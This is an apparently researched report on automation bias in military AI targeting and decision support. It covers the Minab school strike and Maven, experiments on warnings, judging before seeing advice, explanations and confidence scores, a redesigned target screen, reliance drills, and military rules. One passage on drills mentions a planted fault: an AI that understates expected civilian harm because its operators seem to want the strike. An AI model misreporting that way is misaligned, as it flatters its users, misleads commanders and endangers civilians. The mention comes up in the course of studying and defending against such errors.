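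Human reviewers would normally check such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti. Suppose 50 analysts each work 20 hours over those two days, for a total of 1,000 hours. They can spend one hour on each of 1,000 targets. If software lets planners prepare 3,000 targets and nobody adds analysts, each target gets 20 minutes. That might be enough to confirm that a building is still standing, but perhaps not to find old images, compare them and search for a school's name. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September raised a similar concern, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

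The missed error also has possible explanations that do not involve AI. It is unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional step that checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon office that worked on preventing civilian harm. A former branch chief there told the Associated Press that the cut stopped the office's work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026).

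Such a mistake can happen without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting strike killed three Chinese citizens. According to The New York Times, George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin.

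Minab is therefore relevant to how errors pass through a chain of command, but on present evidence it is a weak example of AI damaging anyone's judgement. The unpublished report could change that, for instance by showing that reviewers dropped doubts about the building because Maven had ranked it highly. Palantir's later changes to Maven do not settle the question, since a company can add a safeguard against bad data whether or not its software caused the mistake.

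### What such cases can establish

A well-investigated incident can show that people received a wrong output, acted on it, and skipped a check they could have made. The Tornado inquiry comes closest to showing this, because its members could reconstruct what the crew saw and how the Army had trained them. Such evidence is useful because the experiments on wrong advice seldom involve people who think they are about to die.

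Incidents cannot show how often people rely too much on machines, because an incident becomes famous for how it ended. Suppose machines give crews 1,000 wrong alerts, the crews reject 900, and five of the 100 they accept end in disaster. An investigator who studies the five disasters will find that the crew believed the machine every time, and would find the same if crews had accepted 900 alerts and rejected 100. Petrov's case has the reverse problem, because he is famous for rejecting the alert, and an officer who quietly dismissed a less dramatic false alarm would not be.

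Even for one incident, investigators would have to estimate what the same people would have done unaided. They could partly do this by replaying the recorded data to similar crews and showing the label to only some of them. If 70% of crews fired with the label and 30% without it, the label probably influenced the original decision too, although a replay cannot reproduce the original crew's fear or fatigue. None of the public findings on these four incidents includes such a test.

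A lasting change in judgement would be even harder to detect. Nobody has published before-and-after tests of unaided judgement for the Patriot crews, Petrov, the Israeli officers, the staff who reviewed the targets in Iran or the people involved in the false report on the Chinese ship. The officers might have started making the machine's kind of errors on their own, or they might have become more careful.

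## Changing how AI advice is presented and checked

Experimenters have shown people the same wrong advice in different ways and counted their errors, though nobody has replayed these incidents with a different display. Most of the experiments concern the narrow version of the claim, that wrong advice worsens the decision at hand. A few also tested what people did after the advice stopped. Nearly all the participants were students, online volunteers or health workers.

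### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

The easiest safeguard to add is a one-sentence warning that people read before they start work. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested several such warnings with the tissue samples from their carry-over experiments. As before, the AI mislabelled one type of sample every time, and participants later worked without the AI.

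In Experiment 1, 175 students used the same AI. Some read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was 16.7%. Experiments 2 and 3, with 198 and 243 online volunteers, used a more general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Experiment 3 also had a group that read the warning but never used the AI.

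| Experiment | What people read | Errors on affected samples, AI on | Errors on affected samples, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No information | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

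In Experiment 1, students who read that the AI was "20% wrong" made less than half as many errors with the AI on as students who read nothing about its accuracy. The difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI phase. By then the uninformed students had begun following the AI more often, while those who had read "20% wrong" remained about as cautious as before. The difference between students who read "20% wrong" and those who read "80% correct" could be due to chance, so the evidence for stating the error rate instead of the accuracy is weak, although doing so takes no extra effort.

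The general warning reduced errors in Experiment 2. In Experiment 3 it made little difference while the AI was on, and warned users misjudged about eight times as many of the affected samples as people who worked alone. A warning can therefore reduce the errors that AI advice causes, but sometimes most of them remain.

The evidence that warnings reduce carry-over is also mixed. After the AI was turned off, the differences between groups were not significant in Experiment 1, but in Experiment 2 warned users made about half as many errors as unwarned users. In Experiment 3, unwarned users did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, and warned users did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced carry-over, but warned and unwarned users did not differ significantly, so that experiment alone doesn't show that the warning worked. All three experiments point the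 same way, which is encouraging but far from conclusive.

None of the warnings significantly reduced how often participants carried the AI's error over to evenly split samples. In Experiment 1, students who received no warning put 54% of these samples in the category the AI had wrongly favoured, compared with 45% and 46% in the two groups that were warned. In Experiment 2, the figures were 66% without a warning and 59% with one. An analyst who has read a warning might therefore still lean towards "launcher" when an image is unclear.

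Knowing roughly how often the AI erred also did not stop people from copying its errors. The uninformed students in Experiment 1 estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the truth than either informed group's estimate, yet they copied its errors most.

None of these warnings identified which samples the AI got wrong. For the image tool, a warning that 10% of labels are wrong would overstate the risk by day, when 5% are wrong, and understate it at dusk, when 30% are. A warning that 30% of labels are wrong in low sun would help the analyst decide when to rely on her own reading of the image. This seems likely to work better than a general warning, but the force would first have to discover that the tool makes more errors in low sun.

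Warnings can also make people too distrustful. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less after being warned that it was biased. These experiments also lasted about 15 minutes, whereas a crew that sees the same banner on every shift for a year may well stop reading it.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Another approach is to hide the AI's answer until the person has given one. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants read witness statements and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI also rated the likelihood as high or low. One group made their own judgment first and then chose whether to confirm or modify the AI's rating. The other group did this in the reverse order.

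The first experiment had 150 participants and three cases. In the last case, the AI gave a wrong rating that contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's rating, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards. But once the people who judged first had seen the rating, only 43.2% of them gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who had started with the rating.

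In the judge-first group, only ten of the 74 people ended up with the AI's answer, while 32 gave the right answer and the other 32 chose "medium". The doubt behind a "medium" answer could help a targeting cell if it led someone to look again, but the answer would do harm if the next reader took it as partial confirmation of the target.

The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements, and the AI was wrong in three cases. This time people rated guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI did not, people who judged first gave an average rating of 18.1, and people who had already seen the AI's rating gave 28.2. When the witnesses pointed to guilt but the AI did not, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. The advantage of judging first again disappeared once the AI's wrong rating was on the screen. At that stage, 31.3% of the judge-first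 group judged all three of these cases correctly, compared with 29.5% of the other group.

Judging before seeing the AI's advice improved people's initial answers but did not protect their final answers from the AI's errors. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between the person and the AI.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers in China 12 classroom scenarios, half of them with misleading AI recommendations. One group made their own judgment before seeing the advice, and the other saw the advice first. With misleading advice, the final answers of those who judged first were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the other group. Those who judged first copied the bad recommendation completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8%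 for the other group. With good advice, the two groups were about equally accurate (65.2% and 66.2%), although the study could not rule out a modest loss from judging first.

These experiments may have had different results because they collected the final answer differently. Agudo and colleagues asked people to confirm or modify the AI's rating, which made that rating the starting point again, while Yan's participants entered a final answer of their own. Neither experiment tested whether this difference mattered, but a screen designer could easily copy Yan's version.

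Cadets in the West Point aircraft task also had to answer before seeing any advice, and were then reminded of their answers. This may be one reason they seldom followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues had no group that saw the advice first, so their experiment cannot show whether it was.

Having analysts judge before they see the AI's answer doesn't prevent its earlier answers from influencing them. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people's first answers still drifted towards the AI's. But a force that stores analysts' first answers could at least detect the drift, for instance if their unaided answers at dusk included more launchers every month.

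Having analysts make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice should also slow skill loss, because they keep doing the work themselves, but there is little evidence for this. When Yan tested the teachers without AI about two weeks later, those who had judged first scored 47.2% and those who had seen the advice first scored 40.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The main drawback of judging first is that it takes longer, and neither experiment gives a fair measure of how much longer. Suppose an analyst needs a minute to identify a vehicle from scratch but 20 seconds to check a label. For 1,000 vehicles, judging first would take nearly 17 hours, and checking labels about five and a half. She would also have to look again whenever she and the tool disagreed. The force would lose much of the speed it bought the tool for, and a busy headquarters would be tempted to turn the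 step off.

One way to save time is to show the AI's answer only when it differs from the person's. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) with 86 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. People who saw its answer only after a disagreement were right 93.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from their accuracy when they saw the advice from the start.

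Under that arrangement, people accepted wrong advice after seeing it in 0.9% of decisions, compared with 2.1% when the advice was there from the start. But in another 1.9% of decisions, their own first answer matched the AI's error, so nothing prompted them to look again. Because of this shared blind spot, they agreed with a wrong AI in 2.8% of decisions overall, more often than when the advice was there from the start. Letting people request advice didn't improve overall accuracy either. They asked for it about a quarter of the time and were then more inclined to follow it, whether it was right or wrong.

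The AI's opinion also has to be independent of the person's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, an AI gave its diagnoses for 58 medical cases either before or after seeing the clinician's. Its output included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them and in 3% when it had not. Similarly, if an analyst tells a chatbot "I think this is a launcher, do you agree?", it may just repeat her opinion.

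It is unclear how much officers would gain from these changes. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found a few studies in which experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. Such people would gain less from a safeguard against it. But the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

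### Explanations and confidence scores

The evidence is mixed, and much of it discouraging, on whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors, as many designers hope. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only when the explanation appeared. Vicente and Matute cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together.

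People may read an AI's explanation instead of doing the check it was supposed to encourage. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking while people considered an AI's changes to a shift plan, and found that explanations drew their attention away from the plan itself. People liked the explanations, but accepted about as much advice as before and were no more confident. An analyst who reads an AI's explanation about a "long tubular structure" could similarly spend less time looking at the truck.

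*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies, with 731 people in all, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. An analyst can see at once whether an arrow points to a launch tube, but checking three paragraphs on why an enemy brigade will attack on Thursday would take at least as much effort as making the prediction alone.

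The timing of explanations may also matter. *Adjust for Trust* provides them only when a user's trust is low, on the premise that explanations help wary users consider an AI's advice fairly but can make trusting users rely on it too much. A targeting screen would need some way to measure trust, and asking for a rating after every vehicle would take time the analyst could spend on the image.

Explanations mainly address the narrow version of the claim. Confidence scores are more relevant to misplaced trust, because they are meant to help people judge when to rely on the tool. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong, but showing its past performance probably made people rely on it more even when it was wrong.

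Other scores have worked less well. Kokje and colleagues gave 77 people the AI's verdict on two faces along with a percentage for how similar the faces were, and found that adding the percentage had no benefit overall. When the verdict was right, people who had asked to see the percentage did worse than those who had not. In the nursing study, a bold percentage influenced participants far more than the patient data beside it.

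A confidence score is useful only if it falls when the tool is more likely to be wrong. If the image tool displays "94%" at both noon and dusk but makes more errors at dusk, the score will mislead an analyst who reasonably follows it all day. Before displaying any score, a force should check that about nine in ten of the labels marked "90%" are right, separately for each kind of light and terrain.

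### Pauses, rival explanations and traceable sources

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty judgements. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. They over-relied on the AI less often than people who received ordinary explanations. However, the steps that worked best also tended to frustrate people most, so users may look for ways around them.

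*AI Watchdog* adds that, in one-off decisions, such steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. It also reports that three of them did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in an experiment where 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The steps failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Forecasting what an enemy will do is more like predicting patients' violence than like recognising a truck. A pause gives people time but no new evidence, and an officer can let it pass without reconsidering the decision.

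Asking analysts for a rival explanation gives them something specific to do with the time they have to check an AI's label. But an analyst on her hundredth vehicle will probably type "n/a" in an empty box marked "Why might this be wrong?" It may work better to list specific alternatives, such as a fuel truck or a decoy, and ask which visible feature rules each one out. The closest support comes from *Engaging with AI*, in which an AI that asked people questions significantly improved their ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The list should not come only from the tool that chose the label, because it would then omit any possibility the tool had overlooked.

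Traceable sources help people check a claim against the material behind it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) separates methods that get people to weigh the evidence themselves from those that help them understand the AI. Links to the original image, or from "nuclear components" to the relevant line of a ship's manifest, belong to the first group. *AI Watchdog* cites one result in which people checked an AI's data analysis better when it was broken into steps and assumptions they could edit.

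The case for links rests more on the effort they save than on direct tests. If finding a manifest takes an hour, a busy duty officer won't look for it, but he may open a link. A link doesn't guarantee that he will check, though, since the one-click check in the simulated command task went unused. A chatbot can also cite a real document that doesn't support its claim, so someone has to open the file and read the relevant line.

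### A redesigned target nomination screen

Suppose the analyst's current screen shows a red box around a vehicle, the label "LAUNCHER 94%", a paragraph of reasons and an "Approve" button. These all encourage her to start from the tool's answer. A redesign could combine the more promising safeguards as follows.

| Step | What the new screen does | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| First look | Marks the vehicle without a label and asks for "truck", "launcher" or "can't tell" | Copying a wrong label, and losing practice |
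| Advice | Shows the tool's label and its tested error rate in this light, and keeps her own answer selected | Trusting the tool too much or too little |
| Evidence | Puts the original image, its date and any other source one click away | Passing on a claim that nobody has checked |
| Disagreement | Sends the image to another analyst, who sees neither answer | Giving in to the tool, or stubbornly ignoring it |
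| Approval | Shows the commander who examined the image, the best rival explanation and how many separate sources there are | Mistaking several approvals for several sources |

Using every step for every vehicle would be slow, so the cell could reserve the full process for dusk. In the earlier example of 800 vehicles by day and 200 at dusk, the tool is right 70% of the time at dusk and the analysts are right 85% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the first analyst and the tool will agree on the right answer for 119 of the dusk vehicles and on the wrong answer for nine. They will disagree about the other 72. The second analyst settles those and gets about 11 wrong.

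That leaves about 20 errors at dusk, compared with 30 if the first analyst worked alone and 60 if she always followed the tool. By day the analyst still checks the tool's labels and accepts them, and gets 760 of the 800 right. Overall, the cell labels about 940 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, compared with 930 when the analyst switched between the tool and her own judgement.

If identifying a vehicle takes a minute and checking a label takes 20 seconds, the new process takes about nine hours of analysts' time, compared with about five and a half hours for checking every label on the old screen. It produces ten more correct answers than her best mixed approach, and far more than blindly trusting the tool at dusk. An armed force would have to decide whether that improvement is worth the extra staff.

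The nine shared errors are the weak point, because nobody is alerted when the first analyst and the tool agree on a wrong label. There would be more of these errors if the images the tool mislabels are also hard for people. The cell could send one in ten of the agreed labels to the second analyst. This would catch only about one of the nine errors on a typical evening, but over several weeks it would show how common shared errors are.

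At the approval step, the commander might read: "Probably a launcher. Two analysts examined the image separately. Could be a fuel truck. No other source. Expected to stay until morning." The last sentence may be the most useful, because the commander then knows there is time to send a drone for another look. The options should therefore include "hold" and "find out more" as well as "approve" and "reject". To limit the triage trap, the commander should also be able to see what the software filtered out.

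This screen is an example, and safeguards that work separately may not work together. A military force would have to test the screen on its own analysts, including at the end of a long shift, and compare their errors with those made using the old screen.

### When a decision must take seconds

An air defence crew may have ten seconds to decide whether a radar track is a missile. Time pressure seems to increase reliance on AI. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 people estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. The average weight they gave the advice rose from 0.49 without a time limit to 0.55 with one. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that time pressure lowered accuracy and made people worse at telling when to follow the advice.

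The same study found that the prospect of losing money instead led people to spend 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice. High stakes might therefore make officers more careful when they have time, but a crew that believes a missile is coming cannot take longer to decide.

Most features of the redesigned screen don't help a crew with ten seconds to decide. The crew has no time to read an explanation, open a source or wait for a second analyst, and a forced pause could kill them if the missile is real. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice can still work if the task is simple and visual, like the West Point aircraft task. It helps a radar crew less, because they may have only a fast-moving radar track and the software's label to judge.

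Only safeguards that designers and commanders can prepare beforehand remain. The screen can show a single word, such as "UNRELIABLE", when the tool is working in conditions where tests show it often fails. It can also show one likely alternative to the tool's label, such as "friendly aircraft, transponder off", beside the sign that would distinguish it. The software can omit a label if tests show that it is wrong more often than the crew would be without it.

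The display should also show clearly what the weapon will do if the crew does nothing, and whether it will fire as soon as they make it ready. This information could have mattered in the second Patriot shootdown.

Some decisions seem to need an answer within seconds only because the queue is long. The school at Minab had been separate from the naval base for about ten years, and the officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship still had time to reread the report. A screen could show how long each target will remain within reach, so that officers use the ten-second procedure only for missiles and the full procedure for buildings.

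## Training, testing and rules for commanders and staff

A well-designed screen can put the original image one click away, but the analyst still has to expect that the label might be wrong. One of the more promising ways to teach her this is to give her wrong labels on purpose, even though people in the carry-over experiments picked up the AI's mistakes from such labels.

### When an AI's errors teach caution

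If the AI tool mislabels a fuel truck at dusk and nobody corrects it, a trainee counts the label as another success for the tool. If an instructor tells her straight afterwards that it was a truck, she trusts the tool a little less at dusk and learns what a truck looks like in low sun. She needs to know which label was wrong, because in the tissue experiments, merely noticing that the AI made errors did not protect people.

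In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested training with deliberate machine faults on 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by calling up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

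The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training. These students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after each 20-minute unit. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout training.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the others had learned in training. Armed forces would prefer people to experience that first failure in a simulator. In targeting, people might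 not learn from it at all, because they would have no equivalent of a pressure gauge to alert them that the aid had missed a launcher.

The training did not help students catch a different kind of error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. So an analyst who has trained on launchers that the tool missed may be no better at rejecting a truck that it labels a launcher, and her training has to include both kinds of error.

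These were small groups of students, tested on the same day they trained with the aid, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice does not cure complacency, even in experts. The two findings are compatible because the training reduced one kind of error without preventing it and had no effect on another. A force should expect such training to help mainly with the faults that trainees have practised handling.

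*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, found that an aid's failures influenced people more strongly than good experiences with it did. A few well-chosen failures might therefore offset a long run of correct labels, but they might also put the analyst off a tool that is better than she is.

### How a reliance drill would work

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that organisations routinely run "reliance drills", in which they secretly make their AI's advice worse and check whether users notice. They compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. They count a person as over-reliant if she tries to follow AI advice on a problem that she would solve better alone.

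In their military scenario, operators watch for hostile activity, and an AI combines satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance to alert them to possible threats. The drill has five steps.

1. **Choose the faults.** Leaders pick a range of mistakes, from slightly overstating a harmless signal to an error that could kill people. They want to see which ones get through, and whether the time the AI saves is worth that risk.
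2. **Make it safe.** Hunter and colleagues say that the drill must take place in a dedicated training environment, never in live operations. It can run for a long time, so that operators have to stay alert as they would on a real watch.
3. **Run it and record who notices.** Operators should find the errors by comparing the AI's conclusions with the other data. The organisers flag anyone who fails to report them, especially the obvious ones.
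4. **Look for harm.** The organisers debrief the operators afterwards and tell them where to get mental health support, because such drills can be intense.
5. **Correct the problem.** An individual may get a warning first and a course later. If many operators miss the same error, the force changes its procedure, for instance by adding a checklist.

For the image tool, the organisers might relabel some fuel trucks as launchers, hide a real launcher under netting with no alert from the tool, and replace a current photograph with a two-year-old one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest subtler faults in their memo, such as an AI that understates the expected civilian harm because its operators seem to want the strike.

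The debrief matters because if the analyst accepts a planted error and nobody tells her, she has another wrong label to learn from. The organisers should go through the planted errors one by one, show her the evidence she could have used, and tell her how often the tool really fails and in what conditions.

Hunter and colleagues report no trial of their idea, but they outline one in which about 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted mistakes followed by feedback. A medical review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, also proposes simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice. No armed force has published results from such a drill. The spacecraft experiment comes closest to a test, but its automated aid followed a script.

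An analyst can miss a planted mistake without relying too much on the tool. In a simple version of the drill that Hunter and colleagues describe for medical students, a student passes by reporting every mistake. Suppose the analyst identifies 85% of vehicles correctly without the tool, and the organisers plant ten wrong labels. Even if she ignored the tool, she would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one of the ten wrong (1 − 0.85¹⁰). To show that she relies too much on the tool, the organisers have to compare her with analysts who see the same images without labels. If those analysts get 17 of 20 right and she gets eight, the labels probably caused her extra errors.

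A drill can also lead an analyst to trust a tool too little. By day the tool is right 95% of the time and the analyst 85%. If the organisers plant so many daytime errors that the tool seems right only 80% of the time, she may sensibly decide to rely on herself. On 800 real vehicles she would then make 120 mistakes instead of 40. The organisers could avoid this by planting most of the errors at dusk, when the tool does fail.

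Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that people may overcorrect, become anxious about being tricked, or switch to unmonitored AI tools from the internet. Planted reports could also leak into the files that real chatbots search and lead to another false report about a ship. An officer who has been through many drills might dismiss a strange but real warning as another drill. Keeping drills off live systems reduces both dangers, but soldiers at a training centre will be expecting tricks, so a force could hide the faults in an exercise that seems to be about something else.

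### Testing people and AI together

A drill checks the staff who already use a tool. An armed force also needs to know, before it buys the tool, how its people will perform with it. The Joint Activity Test, the method behind the nursing study, is designed for this. Its developers, writing in AI Frontiers, give three rules:

- test the AI with people, because neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes
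- include cases where the AI does well, poorly and very badly, and report them separately
- do not rely on patching each failure the test finds, because a patch can introduce new faults and no test will find them all

For the image tool, the testers could give one group of analysts a set of images with labels and a similar group the same images without them. The results might look like this invented example.

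| Conditions | Tool alone | Analysts alone | Analysts with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 95% | 85% | 94% |
| Dusk | 70% | 85% | 78% |
| Dusk, with enemy decoys | 20% | 75% | 40% |

If 80% of vehicles appear at noon, 19% at ordinary dusk and 1% among decoys, analysts average about 90% with the tool and 85% without it. A buyer who saw only the average would accept the tool, even though it makes analysts worse at dusk and much worse among decoys, which an enemy would try to use. The developers of the method say their tests helped organisations decide whether to accept a technology, reject it or invest more in it. Here a force might accept the tool for daylight, switch it off at dusk, and ask the maker for a version that copes with decoys.

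The developers admit that such tests are slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on its own, and need expertise. The expense depends on the size of the difference the testers want to detect. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 78% and 85% requires roughly 480 independent judgements in each group, while the same chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 75% requires fewer than 30. The most dangerous failures can therefore be the least expensive to detect, provided that the testers think to include decoys.

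The developers also say that every technology they tested had looked impressive in isolation, and that every test revealed significant vulnerabilities. They advocate their own method, and none of the fields they name is military. Still, an army can run the comparison without adopting the whole method. It can also invite the people who will approve strikes, since a colonel who has watched good analysts fail at dusk may ask better questions later. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends that senior decision-makers take part in testing the systems they will depend on.

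### Practice with the AI switched off

Neither kind of test maintains the analyst's own skill. In a Modern War Institute article, Hay compares the problem to satellite navigation. Units practise with map and compass for when the signal fails, and he wants them to practise for when AI is unavailable, manipulated or wrong. These cases need different exercises, because an analyst who practises only with the network down learns to read images but doesn't learn to question a label the AI has given her.

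*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared aids that took over different amounts of a task. People had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated aid. A force might therefore schedule more unaided practice for staff whose software drafts whole plans than for those whose software only highlights objects.

Nobody knows how much practice is enough, but a little need not take long. Suppose a cell identifies 50 of every 1,000 vehicles without the tool. If each takes a minute instead of the 20 seconds needed with the tool, this adds about 33 minutes of work. If the cell uses old images with confirmed contents, analysts get feedback, and their commander gets a record of each analyst's unaided accuracy that could reveal skill loss or carry-over.

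Staff should practise as teams too. Hay describes NASA flight-deck experiments in which some crews had electronic checklists with automated cues and others had paper checklists. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less before deciding. Scoring each person separately would not reveal this difference. Hay's proposed Army experiments would also compare a sleep-deprived unit with a rested one and vary how the AI presents its advice.

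### What the rules require and what experts advise

Most of these measures are optional. The US directive on autonomy in weapons requires realistic testing, and training for operators and commanders, but it requires neither for software that only makes recommendations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the defence authorisation act for 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, which did not yet exist when they wrote. The framework could require tests with people or only tests of the models, and that choice matters a great deal for addressing human error.

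CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context their staff may use a system, and adjust its settings as conditions change. Operators involved in lethal operations should pass an examination for their role, and units should be recertified regularly. Each unit should also have a responsible AI officer who teaches others, records incidents and reports them up the chain of command, much as safety officers already report mishaps.

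Incident reporting could help a whole force learn from an error that one person found, much as a debrief helps one analyst. If the commands that handled the report on the Chinese ship had known about earlier AI mistakes, somebody might have asked sooner who had identified the cargo. Few people will report their own mistakes if doing so ends their careers. The reports should also include errors that staff caught in time, which are probably more common than disasters and less painful to admit.

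Rosen and Anderson-Samways would make some of this compulsory. Besides the accountability and target reviews described earlier, they want mandatory legal reviews of decision support software as a "means or method of warfare". They also want operators, commanders who rely on the output, and maintenance technicians to be trained in how these systems fail.

Allied rules vary. In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, which provides for senior officers responsible for AI within defence organisations. NATO's principles of responsible use include traceability and reliability, but members carry out these commitments in their own ways. Under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which is not legally binding, states should train people well enough to reduce automation bias. The European Union's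 AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but exempts those used exclusively for military purposes.

| Measure | Status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training and realistic tests for autonomous weapons | Required by US directive | Leaves out software that only recommends |
| Standard assessment of AI models | US law provides for a framework | May not test people with the models |
| Describing sources and uncertainty in US intelligence reports | Required by analytic standards | Staff may still omit that a chatbot was the source |
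| Reviewing planned targets again before a strike | Procedure at US Central Command, tightened after Minab | Covers one command |
| Operator examinations, unit certification, AI officers, incident records | Advised by CSET | Commanders can decline |
| Legal reviews and training in how the software fails | Advised by Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Needs a change of policy |
| Reliance drills | Proposed by Hunter and colleagues | No published trial |

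The US military also doesn't have to pause and investigate after a serious failure. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which is meant to secure its long-term funding. Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause would have drawbacks in wartime, but it could be limited to one kind of target or one source of data, much as air forces ground a single type of aircraft after a crash.

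### The changes to Maven after Minab

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike on the school. According to the summary in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

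These changes address the known error at Minab quite directly. The school appeared in business listings, so a comparison with public sources could have flagged the error. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope for automated checks against services such as Google Maps. But Maven cannot correct the military's official databases. Unless a person fixes the entry, anyone who uses the database without Maven will still see the school listed as a military site.

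The flags could also create a new omission error if reviewers assume that Maven has cleared every target it does not flag. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets have outdated entries, and reviewers used to find 12 of them, missing eight. If Maven flags 15 and reviewers stop checking the rest, five get through, three fewer than before. If Maven flags only ten, ten get through, two more than before. But if reviewers still find 60% of the ten that Maven misses, only four get through. Central Command has not published actual figures for these rates. A joint test could supply them if it included targets with outdated entries that Maven does not flag.

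A warning also has to make people stop before they act. Before the strikes on Iran, commanders reportedly bypassed database warnings that intelligence was out of date. If the same commanders can dismiss the new warnings with one click, the software may only provide a clearer record of what they ignored. Requiring a second officer's signature and a stated reason for each override would be a small change that makes it harder to rush.

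### Can people keep up at all?

Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, think most of this effort is based on a mistake. In the first part of their series (Gerras and Hill, 2024), they argue that military AI will surpass the intuition of even the most experienced commanders. In the second, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (Hill and Gerras, 2024), they say that even if human judgement is valuable, people won't be able to supply it in a fast, high-intensity war.

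They describe how sensors and autonomous weapons produce more decisions, faster, until a queue forms in front of the people who must approve them. Those people cannot slow the pace, and asking for help is useless when everyone else is overloaded, so they improvise. They may approve many recommendations as one bundle, accept whatever the AI says, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. All three clear the queue but leave the AI in control of decisions that the force still describes as human.

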